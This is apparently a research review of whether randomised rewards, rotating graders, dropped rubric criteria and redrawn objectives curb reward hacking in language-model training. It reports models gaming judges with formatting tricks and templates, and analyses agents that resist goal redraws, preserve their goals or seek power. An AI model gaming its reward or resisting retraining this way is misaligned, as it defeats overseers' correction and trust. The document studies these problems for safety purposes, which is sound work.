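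In another experiment, 20 of the 10,000 features carried some information about the label, and the researcher could still find a good classifier through Thresholdout. So the method hides chance patterns without hiding real ones, which reward noise cannot do. It has two independent samples, and a chance pattern usually appears in only one of them. A real pattern appears in both, so the program can confirm it by returning the training average.

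Reward training lacks several of the conditions that this guarantee depends on:

- *The errors must be accidents of sampling.* A holdout set drawn at random from the right population gets closer to the truth as it grows. A grader that gives full marks for a trick will do so on any number of questions, and Thresholdout would accurately report the high score.
- *The program must limit its answers.* Someone who repeats an overfitting query to average out the noise uses up the budget. In training, the model receives a newly randomised score for every answer, with no budget to stop it from averaging them.
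- *There must be a separate sample for comparison.* Ordinary reward training provides one score per answer and nothing independent to check it against.
- *The values must lie between 0 and 1.* Many automatic graders meet this condition, but a reward model's scores may have no limit.

Developers could still use Thresholdout to monitor training. If they had a hidden set of questions with reliable answers, they could check the model against it many times without overfitting to it, but the reward would be as easy to exploit as before.

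### Averaging through randomised defences

Computer security researchers have tried to defeat optimisation with unseen random draws, with discouraging results. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier fail, such as a photograph with changes too small to notice. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, the direction that increases the classifier's error fastest. Some defences therefore randomise the input or the network so the gradient is different each time.

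Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked by making the gradient misleading or hard to calculate. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. To attack the randomised ones, they calculated the gradient for many random draws and took the average. If t is a random change to the input x, and f measures the classifier's response, then

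∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

so the average gradient is the gradient of the average response, and an attacker can follow it as if nothing were random.

One defence randomly resized each image and padded it with a random border. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and called an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used such an attack to reduce the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Another defence switched off parts of the network at random, and its developers had tested it only against single-step attacks. Averaging ten gradients at each step also reduced its accuracy to 0%. The attackers knew the odds of each random draw but not its result, as would be the case if designers randomised an AI's objective and kept the draws hidden.

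A policy gradient already averages over many answers, so training can average out the noise without anyone designing an attack. This may take many more samples than it took Athalye and colleagues, because they had full access to the network they were attacking, whereas a model in training only receives scores. They argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. That standard seems too strict for a training run that will definitely stop at a set point, but it is reasonable for developers who expect to train for longer, or with larger batches, in the future.

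According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose a randomised defence now have to check that it doesn't merely obscure the gradient. Developers could test reward noise similarly by repeating the training with more answers per update or many more updates. If reward hacking returned, the noise would only have delayed it.

### Reward dithering

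The most direct recent experiments on reward noise aimed to speed up learning rather than prevent over-optimisation. Wei and colleagues trained language models with GRPO on rewards that take only a few values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The updates were erratic, almost vanishing when nearly all the answers in a group earned the same reward and sometimes becoming very large when a previously failing answer succeeded. Their method, ReDit (reward dithering), adds a small random number to each reward before GRPO compares the answers.

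The main tests used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. The geometry test used a version that also reads images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with normally distributed noise.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.9 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 39.0 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Geometry3K (geometry with diagrams) | 40.4 | 43.1 | 44.7 |

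The noise also made training faster. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with noise were more accurate than the models trained without it were after 9,000 steps.

Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit of noise to the extra variance, which seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' view that lower variance makes training more stable. Both could be right, because they used different kinds of reward. Fu and colleagues used a reward model that gives a continuous score, and Wei and colleagues found that noise made no noticeable difference with that kind of reward. Noise appears to help only when rewards are so coarse that many answers get the same score.

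It is less clear how the noise helps. Its standard deviation was about 0.03, which would shrink the signal from an evenly split group by less than 0.2%. It has much more effect on groups whose rewards would otherwise be identical, because the rescaling in GRPO magnifies it into a full-sized random update. But that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on GSM8K also rose by 1.6 points with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the rescaling. The main comparisons have no error bars, so some of the smaller gains might be luck.

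Wei and colleagues measured only accuracy, not reward hacking. They regarded their rule-based rewards as practically impossible to hack, so their experiments could not have shown whether noise prevents hacking. The noise was also far too small to hide an exploit. By the sample-size formula, one or two scores are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 when the noise is 0.03. Detecting the same difference would take around 130 scores at the highest noise level they tried, about 0.29, but performance had already begun to decline by then. On this evidence, noise harms learning well before it is large enough to conceal much.

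### Flat optima

Noise might also discourage exploits by moving a model away from solutions that depend on precise parameter settings. An optimum is sharp if small changes to the model's parameters lower its score a lot, and flat if they make little difference. Suppose a sharp exploit scores 10, but only 4 if the key parameter moves one step either way, while an honest solution scores 8 at all three settings. If the parameter jumps at random among the three, the exploit averages 6, less than the honest solution's 8.

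That example adds noise to the parameters, though, not to the reward. Reward noise changes the parameters only indirectly, through the updates, and it has the least effect when the model has settled on one answer. In a choice between two answers, the variance that reward noise adds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. When the model chooses an exploit 99% of the time, the added variance is only 4% of what it was at 50%. Reward noise might therefore stop a model from settling on an exploit, but it would do little to change a model that had already settled on one.

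Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training towards flat optima without adding noise to the reward. They subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so the penalty is large where the score changes steeply. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program calculates the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, calculates the gradient again and compares the two.

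Their theoretical argument assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, so similar answers have similar value. If the proxy gives very different scores to two similar answers, at least one score must be wrong. The proxy is therefore likely to be inaccurate where its scores change steeply. The proof covers continuous actions, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is hard to define for text. In mathematics, for instance, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

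Ackermann and colleagues did measure hacking. They trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, using another small language model as the judge, and compared the judge's scores with true accuracy. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to inflate the judge's scores by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. Its score rose sharply, while its accuracy peaked early. The table shows true accuracy after training, averaged over three runs for the smaller model.

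| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than it started, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. The gradient also grew longer as the hacking began, so developers might be able to use its length as a warning sign.

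These results support the idea of avoiding sharp exploits, but they don't establish that random rewards would avoid them. The gradient penalty targets steepness directly, whereas reward noise adds variance wherever the model is still undecided. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour an optimum that is flat but wrong, although they did not see this happen. A grader that rewards length might create such an optimum, since small changes to a long answer would leave it long and highly rated.

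### Random and corrupted rewards

Random mistakes by a grader mostly slow training down. Suppose an automatic verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. On average, a right answer then receives t − f more reward than a wrong one, a difference known as Youden's index. If a program reverses 20% of a perfect verifier's verdicts at random, the difference falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training still favours right answers but with a weaker signal.

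An exploit also survives these reversals. If the original verifier always accepted a certain wrong answer, the randomised one accepts it 80% of the time, as often as it accepts a right answer. The right answer therefore still earns no more reward on average than the wrong one.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) summarises three studies from 2026, and the results it reports fit this calculation. Plesner and colleagues found that with verifier noise of up to 20%, performance on validation questions stayed within one point of that achieved without noise. Rad and colleagues concluded that noise changes how long training takes but not its final result, provided Youden's index is positive. Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors instead, and found that these could delay learning, halt it early or make performance collapse. As summarised, all three results concern how well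 the models learned the task, not how often they hacked the reward.

When rewards are completely random, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, so the basic theory predicts no systematic learning. Yet Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards can improve the task performance of Qwen models. Wei and colleagues cite this finding, and tested ReDit on other model families partly because of it. One possible explanation for the improvement is that GRPO limits how far an update can change an answer's probability, so positive and negative random rewards need not cancel out. The finding is a reason not to credit every improvement under noisy rewards to the noise itself, especially in experiments that use only Qwen models.

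Li and colleagues measured hacking directly, in an experiment small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. They trained a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, while keeping the verifier's error rate constant.

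Before this training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, that proportion fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the proportion ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs and averaged 16%, while true accuracy averaged 84%. The difference was much clearer with GRPO, where the proportion fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all had the same one.

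The difference arises because one set of parameters handles all the problems. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 lowers that answer's probability, and this carries over to the problem where it earns a reward. If the verifier accepts the answer on every problem, nothing lowers its probability. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared the same wrong answer.

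They then compared two repairs to a verifier that had both kinds of error. One removed the shared wrong answer, the other removed all the separate ones, and both corrected the same number of mistakes. True accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. With a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's scores stayed above 97% in every case, so developers would have seen nothing wrong during training.

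The experiment is far smaller than any practical system, and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in the network instead of letting it discover them. They also kept the verifier's errors fixed, so they did not test random rewards. But their results suggest that scattered errors do much less damage than an error that recurs across many problems. Reward noise adds scattered errors but leaves the recurring one in place, since the favoured wrong answer still receives as much reward on average. To turn a recurring error into scattered ones, designers would have to change which answers the grader accepts.

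## Rotating between several graders

Unlike adding noise to a single grader's scores, rotating between graders can discourage an exploit even if a model maximises only its average reward, because another grader may not overrate the same answer.

Suppose a developer draws one of five graders at random for each batch of training answers. Honest work scores 5 with every grader. Each grader also has its own loophole, which scores 10 with that grader and 0 with the other four, and all five share a loophole that scores 3. If one grader did all the scoring, the model would learn to use that grader's loophole and score 10. If graders are drawn at random and the model can't see which one was drawn, the same loophole averages 10/5 = 2 and the shared loophole still scores 3, so honest work scores highest.

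More graders give more protection against separate loopholes. With five graders, a separate loophole has to be worth more than 25 to beat honest work, and with twenty it has to be worth more than 100. Extra graders don't help against a shared loophole. If it were worth 6 instead of 3, the model would use it no matter how many graders the developer added, as long as they all had the same flaw.

The model must also be unable to tell which grader it faces. If it can tell, it uses that grader's loophole and earns 10 again. It doesn't need to be certain, because a guess that is right with probability p earns 10p on average, which is more than honest work earns when p is above 50%. A developer who sent all coding questions to one grader and all medical questions to another would make the grader easy to guess.

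Separate loopholes can also act like a shared one if a single answer can exploit several of them. Suppose each of the five graders overrates a different stock phrase. An answer that includes all five phrases scores 10 whichever grader the developer draws.

### What the random draw adds

Averaging all five graders' scores for every answer would create the same incentives as drawing one grader at random: 5 points for honest work, 3 for the shared loophole and 2 for a separate one. The protection comes from the variety of graders, and the main advantage of drawing one at random is needing only a fifth of the grading.

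Using one grader at a time instead of all five makes the scores noisier. A loophole in only one grader earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, a standard deviation of 4, whereas the five-grader average is always 2. The developer should use the same grader for all the answers to a question. Otherwise one answer might score higher than another only because it got a more lenient grader.

The random draw can do better than a plain average if the training program rescales the rewards, as GRPO does. Suppose a separate loophole earns 30 from its own grader and nothing from the other four. It averages 6, so a model scored by the plain average would use it. After GRPO's rescaling, the size of that lead no longer matters. If half the answers in a group are honest and half use the loophole, the loophole gets +1 when its own grader does the scoring and −1 when any other grader does. That averages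 −0.6, so training favours honest work. The effect is that of a majority vote among the graders. A developer could get the same result without randomness by rescaling each grader's scores before averaging them, but would have to run all five graders on every answer.

If each answer gets only one score, the developer can't see when graders disagree. A 10 from one grader looks the same whether the others would have given 10 or 0. Five scores of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 would be a strong hint that something was wrong.

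### Random principles

Constitutional AI is an early, well-known use of randomly drawn criteria. Bai and colleagues (2022) developed the method to train a chatbot to be harmless without human judgements of harm. They wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful of two answers. For each of 182,831 pairs of answers, they drew a principle at random and had a language model apply it. They then used these choices and human choices about helpfulness to train a single reward model.

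The random draws affected the reward model's training data. The reward model was fixed before the chatbot began reinforcement learning, so the chatbot was never scored by a random grader. Bai and colleagues report that drawing from several principles made the reward model's behaviour notably more robust than using one principle throughout, but they describe this as a qualitative impression and give no figures.

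The random principles did not prevent over-optimisation. After too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Many of the principles were quite similar, and the same kind of model applied them all, so the resulting grades could easily have had the same flaws. Bai and colleagues also rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

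It is not clear how much the number of principles matters. In an earlier stage of the method, the model revised its answers according to randomly drawn principles, and using more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, later found that large models could learn to be harmless from a single general principle, but concluded that specific principles are also useful.

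### Random criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to randomising the objective during training. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets. At each training step, the method removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward. The reward used the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers to a question, so their scores were comparable.

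They trained Qwen models on medical and science questions, with rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria, and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on different questions and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters. The scores are from the stronger judge, and the last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600. The last column is the percentage of criteria that GPT-4o mini accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

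| Training | Best score | Late score | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Without dropout, the answers late in training were mostly templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but added little content. Dropout still had an advantage when Yang and colleagues trained for about 50% longer.

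Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated only one run, in which they trained the four-billion-parameter model on medical questions and dropped half the criteria. Its late score was 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric. The main results use the first run and show a 3-point gain, but the second run shows none. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be luck, and the science results for the two smaller models are in the same direction.

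The theory behind the method is closely related to reward noise. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, whichever criteria produced the lead. Before GRPO's rescaling, the average incentive is therefore the same as with the full rubric. The variance of the lead is

f(1 − f)·Σ(wₖδₖ)²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the answer is above its group's average on that criterion.

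Suppose an exploit gains 10 points on one criterion, and an honest improvement gains 1 point on each of ten. With f = 50%, both gains average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the exploit and about 1.6 for the honest improvement, so the exploit takes about ten times as many draws to detect. Noise added to the whole reward would affect both equally. However, an exploit that satisfies many criteria at once, such as a template, gets much less noise than one that relies on a single criterion.

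Yang and colleagues treat this as intuition and do not claim to have shown that it is the cause. GRPO's rescaling may also contribute, because it reduces the influence of a single heavily weighted criterion, just as it limited the 30-point loophole.

Duplicate criteria weaken the protection. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each separately with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping criteria with similar wording as a block, which removes all three half the time. In their main comparisons, this raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain was measured against the weaker of two runs with separate dropping, and the stronger one beat both runs with blocks.

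Dropping too many criteria also does harm. On the medical questions, dropping 20% to 50% of them did at least slightly better than using the full rubric, but dropping 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than the full rubric.

The experiment used the same judge throughout, so it did not test rotation between judges. Even with half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge rejected 30% to 37% of the criteria that GPT-4o mini had accepted in late answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such methods don't fix the rubric's own defects. It proposes fixing them before training starts, which is compatible with these methods.

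Occasionally adding the stronger judge to the rotation would not have changed the incentives much. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so using it for one batch in 20 would nearly double the grading bill. A loophole that scores 10 with GPT-4o mini and 0 with the stronger judge would still average 9.5.

### Errors that graders share

Language models used as judges probably share many flaws. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Its list of known biases includes a preference for long answers and for flattery. Rotating between judges averages out the noise, but it reduces bias only to the extent that the judges' biases differ.

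Suppose the graders' biases for an answer each have a standard deviation of σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The average bias of n graders then has a standard deviation of

σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each grader's bias has standard deviation σ and the biases are unrelated, the average bias of five graders has standard deviation 0.45σ. If the correlation between each pair of biases is 0.5, five graders reduce it only to 0.77σ, and no number of graders can bring it below 0.71σ. Adding a grader with different flaws is then more useful than adding several similar ones.

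Some evidence suggests that exploits carry over between judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to write adversarial answers while training against judges that reason before they score. Answers of this kind also did well on common benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge. The paper warns against relying on one judge and suggests combining several judges or prompts. That advice is sensible, but rotation would give less protection against exploits that already work on another judge, because they rely partly on flaws the judges share.

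Early experiments on reward-model ensembles mostly combined the models' scores instead of drawing one model at random, but the averaging argument still makes them relevant. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold model labels the training data for smaller reward models, and researchers then use it to check whether optimising against the smaller models produces better answers.

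Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that a plain average of the smaller models gave little improvement in those experiments. They consider ensembles more promising when combined with caution, such as optimising the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same comparisons can easily inherit the same errors, even if their other flaws differ.

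### Replacing the grader between rounds

Developers can also keep one grader for a whole round of training and then replace it. In the five-grader example, this would remove most of the protection. Given enough time with each grader, the model would learn each loophole in turn and finish training still exploiting the last grader's. Replacing graders this slowly helps only if the new grader corrects the errors the model has learned to exploit.

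Wolf and colleagues tested this kind of correction over four rounds. In each round, a gold reward model with seven billion parameters compared pairs of answers written by the latest version of a small language model. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model against it. They repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

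The gap between the new reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold scores became negative once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, but in the fourth they stayed positive at similar distances if each round had restarted from the original language model.

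The improvement seems to come from correcting the grader, since the design did not use unpredictability. The most effective approach trained each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. Using only the latest comparisons did worse, even though the new grader then had less in common with the old one. A reward model trained without the earlier comparisons may no longer recognise exploits from earlier rounds. When the reward models were small, averaging those from all the rounds was no better than using the latest one. Both averaging and optimising the lowest score improved considerably with larger reward models.

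Replacing the grader also did little to help a language model that had already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same language model from round to round, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting again from the original model avoided this, but discarded any useful behaviour learned in earlier rounds.

Developers can repair a reward function without replacing it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward function that a person has written. One of their examples rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, and the cars learn to block a motorway entrance so that nobody can join. The repair method repeats four steps:

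1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy.
3. Learn a correction from these comparisons, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that people reject.
4. Add the correction to the original reward function.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, with simulated human preferences and three random seeds. By the end, it matched or outperformed every alternative on every task, including methods that learned a reward function from scratch. Those methods were often unstable, because a small change in the reward function could cause a large change in behaviour. This instability is a reason to be careful about replacing graders entirely. Even with the repaired reward function, training for longer eventually made the results worse in a task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient.

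### Averages, worst cases and disagreement

A developer can do more with scores from several graders than average them. The table compares four rules, using the five graders from the start of this section. It adds a separate loophole worth 30, and an excellent honest answer that scores 9 with four graders and 4 with a fifth that undervalues it. In the last column, the developer draws two different graders at random, uses the lower of their scores, and averages the result over many draws.

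| Answer | Average of five | Lowest of five | Average minus half the standard deviation | Lower of two random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Separate loophole worth 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate loophole worth 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent answer | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Shared loophole worth 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging the graders' scores ranks the larger separate loophole above ordinary honest work. Using the lowest score prevents this but also rejects the excellent answer, because one low score is enough to rule it out. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the average keeps the excellent answer and rejects both separate loopholes.

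Drawing two graders at random does equally well in this example, with two-fifths of the grading, and keeps some of the information about how the graders disagree. It would fail against a large loophole that two or more graders share, and none of the four rules lowers the score of a loophole that all five share.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply the worst-case rule without needing several graders. They start with one proxy and a reference policy, and consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest reward.

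Let g be how far the new policy's average proxy reward is above the reference policy's, measured in standard deviations. Let D be the χ² divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's. The worst-case improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(D − g²)

The first term is what the policy would gain on average. If designers drew a reward function at random from this set, with no bias towards either side of the proxy, the parts unrelated to the proxy would cancel out, and a risk-neutral agent would just maximise the original proxy. The second term is the extra caution, which grows as the policy's behaviour becomes more unusual.

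With r = 0.9 and g = 2, for example, the guaranteed improvement is 1.36 if D is 5, but only 0.06 if D is 20. With r = 0.4, it is slightly negative at D = 5. The formula assumes that the new policy takes only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. The correlation puts no limit on how bad an action could be if the reference policy never takes it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a simple gardening task and language-model training. It had better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case results are partly expected, because the method maximises worst-case reward. A more independent test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several levels of correlation. In the traffic and pandemic tasks,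 the method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. In language-model training, a reward-model ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward.

The designers still have to choose r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best value. They tried several for each task and chose values between 0.3 and 0.9. A worst-case policy can also be too cautious if it has to guard against implausible reward functions, so a second version considers only weighted combinations of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. That version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features that were absent from training.

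A gentler approach is to discount rewards where the estimates disagree. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measures disagreement among several networks that estimate the long-term value of an action, and among simulated human annotators. The more they disagree about an action, the less its reward counts. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid worlds, and tested the method on simulated robots as well.

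The method assumes that the reward's likely error increases with disagreement. That is plausible when an agent tries something unfamiliar, but a shared flaw can cause a large error with no disagreement. The value networks start from different random settings and learn from the same rewards, so their estimates should converge as the agent gains experience with an exploit. After that, only disagreement among the annotators about how good the exploit was could reveal it. If they all overrated it equally, it would keep its full reward.

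## Objectives that change over time

An agent that expects its designers to replace its objective may act on that expectation before anything changes. Suppose that on Monday an agent can either build a press, which will make 10 paperclips on Tuesday and nothing else, or gather material, which it can turn into 8 paperclips, 8 cups or 8 spoons on Tuesday. If its goal is paperclips on both days, the press is better. But if the designers announce that on Monday night they will draw Tuesday's goal at random from the three goods, the agent's choice depends on which goal it uses on Monday to judge Tuesday's results.

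One kind of agent cares only about its present goal. If that goal is making paperclips, it wants there to be paperclips on Tuesday even if it will be making cups by then. With the press, it can expect only 3.3 paperclips, because there is a two-thirds chance that by Tuesday it will no longer want to make them. It would get 10 if it prevented the draw, so it has a strong reason to do so.

A second kind of agent tries to maximise the reward it will get on Tuesday, under whatever goal it has then. The press is worth 3.3 to this agent and the stock is worth 8, so it gathers the stock.

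A third kind of agent considers only Monday's results. It has no reason to resist the draw of its next objective or prepare for it, but nothing restrains how it pursues Monday's objective. If it could, it would melt down tools needed on Tuesday to make one more paperclip on Monday.

| What the agent cares about | Value of press | Value of stock | Most it would give up to stop the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
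| Its present goal | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Its reward under Tuesday's goal | 3.3 | 8 | 2 |
| Monday only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the second agent would prefer to avoid the draw, because with a fixed goal it could build the press and earn 10. It resists less because the stock protects it from most of the loss.

Redrawing the short-sighted agent's goal does little to prevent over-optimisation, even though this agent looks safest in the table. It still has as much reason to use any exploit that pays off within a day. The designers could redraw the goal every hour to rule out exploits that take longer than an hour, but the agent would then also neglect legitimate work that takes that long.

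Training could produce any of these agents. Training that adds up rewards across many redraws should favour the second kind, while training that ends each episode before the next redraw should favour the third. A model that has already settled on a goal and then learns that its developers plan to retrain it is closer to the first.

### Resources that suit every goal

The second agent switches to the stock well before the goal becomes completely unpredictable. The press is worth more only if the chance that Tuesday's goal is paperclips is above 80%. If there is a 30% chance that the designers hold the draw, the chance of paperclips is 70% (no draw) + 10% (a draw that picks paperclips) = 80%, and the two plans are worth the same. Adding goods to the list lowers the value of the press further but leaves the value of the stock at 8, as long as the stock can be used to make the new goods too.

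For a real system, the stock might be money, computing power or access to other people's accounts. Designers would redraw the objective to discourage extreme strategies that suit only one objective. Acquiring money can be just as extreme, but it is useful under nearly all objectives, so redrawing would do little to discourage it, just as changing graders does not remove a flaw they all share.

The stock is valuable only because the agent can choose what to make after it sees the new goal. If it had to decide on Monday what to make, the stock would average 8/3, or about 2.7, and the press would be the better choice. Designers could force the agent to decide before seeing the goal by drawing the goal only after the goods were finished, but the agent would then maximise the average objective, just as if nothing were random.

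Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a general measure of this kind of flexibility. They define the POWER of a situation s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[B(s, R) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and B(s, R) is the highest total reward an agent could get from s onwards under R, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. POWER is therefore how well an ideal agent would do from s, averaged over all the goals it might have.

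Suppose each situation's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent must accept the reward there. If the agent can choose the better of two situations and stay there, POWER rises to 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With n situations to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1), so the tenth situation adds less than 0.01.

Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries, because a shutdown leaves it with only one option.

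In their theory, the distribution can represent an observer's beliefs about an agent's reward function. A random redraw makes it part of the agent's own future. If the designers redraw the reward function when the agent is in s, and never change it again, the best total the agent can expect is

E[B(s, R)] = (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER(s) + E[R(s)]

If every situation has the same average reward, an agent of the second kind will want to be in the situation with the highest POWER when its objective is redrawn. The designers would have given it a direct reason to seek POWER, even if its first objective gave it none.

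The result has limits. POWER depends on the distribution, and Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that rewards only being shut down gives the shut-down state the most POWER. Designers who run the lottery can choose the distribution, so they could look for goals that share no useful resource. In the example, the press would win again if the stock made only 3 of each good. But it is hard to think of a varied list of real tasks for which money and computing power would be of so little use. The theorems also describe optimal behaviour, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to systems that learn for later work.

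Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises a related 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. This assumption leaves the agent's behaviour in new situations almost unconstrained. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise better than this. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. The reply is convincing for ordinary training, but it would not help designers who drew the objective at random from a wide list, because they would be making each objective equally likely themselves.

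### Whether an agent has to protect its goal

On the forum LessWrong, Austin Long argues that an agent would not prepare at all for a new goal it could not predict. Long was replying to the claim that an agent which foresees a new goal will start pursuing it immediately. In the example, the agent wants cups and expects to want paperclips later. Long argues that it would not build a paperclip factory if this meant having even slightly fewer cups, and that it would reduce the chance of its goal changing if it could. Long adds that an agent unable to predict its new goal would have no reason to build the factory either, since the new goal could just as easily be to minimise paperclips.

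The last argument holds for a factory that runs by itself. If it makes 10 paperclips whatever happens, it is worth +10 to a future maximiser and −10 to a future minimiser, which averages zero. But a minimiser that owned an ordinary factory could leave it switched off. The factory would then be worth 10 to a maximiser and 0 to a minimiser, an average of 5, so an agent of the second kind might still build it. The argument also doesn't apply to general resources, which are useful to both maximisers and minimisers.

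Another commenter, who uses the name Gerardus Mercator, also holds that an agent judges the future by its present goal. If a paperclip maximiser knew that it would start minimising paperclips after a year, Mercator would expect it to destroy itself just before the change, or to build a successor that kept the original goal. Mercator also argues that an agent would gain nothing by using its predicted future goal. An agent that could foresee changing its mind would change it immediately, so the prediction would average out to its present goal.

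That last point holds for an agent that changes its mind because it learns something, since a well-informed agent can't predict which way new evidence will move it. An agent can, however, predict the effect of a lottery held by someone else. The paperclip agent knows on Monday that there is a two-thirds chance it will want something else on Tuesday, and thinking more about paperclips won't change that chance.

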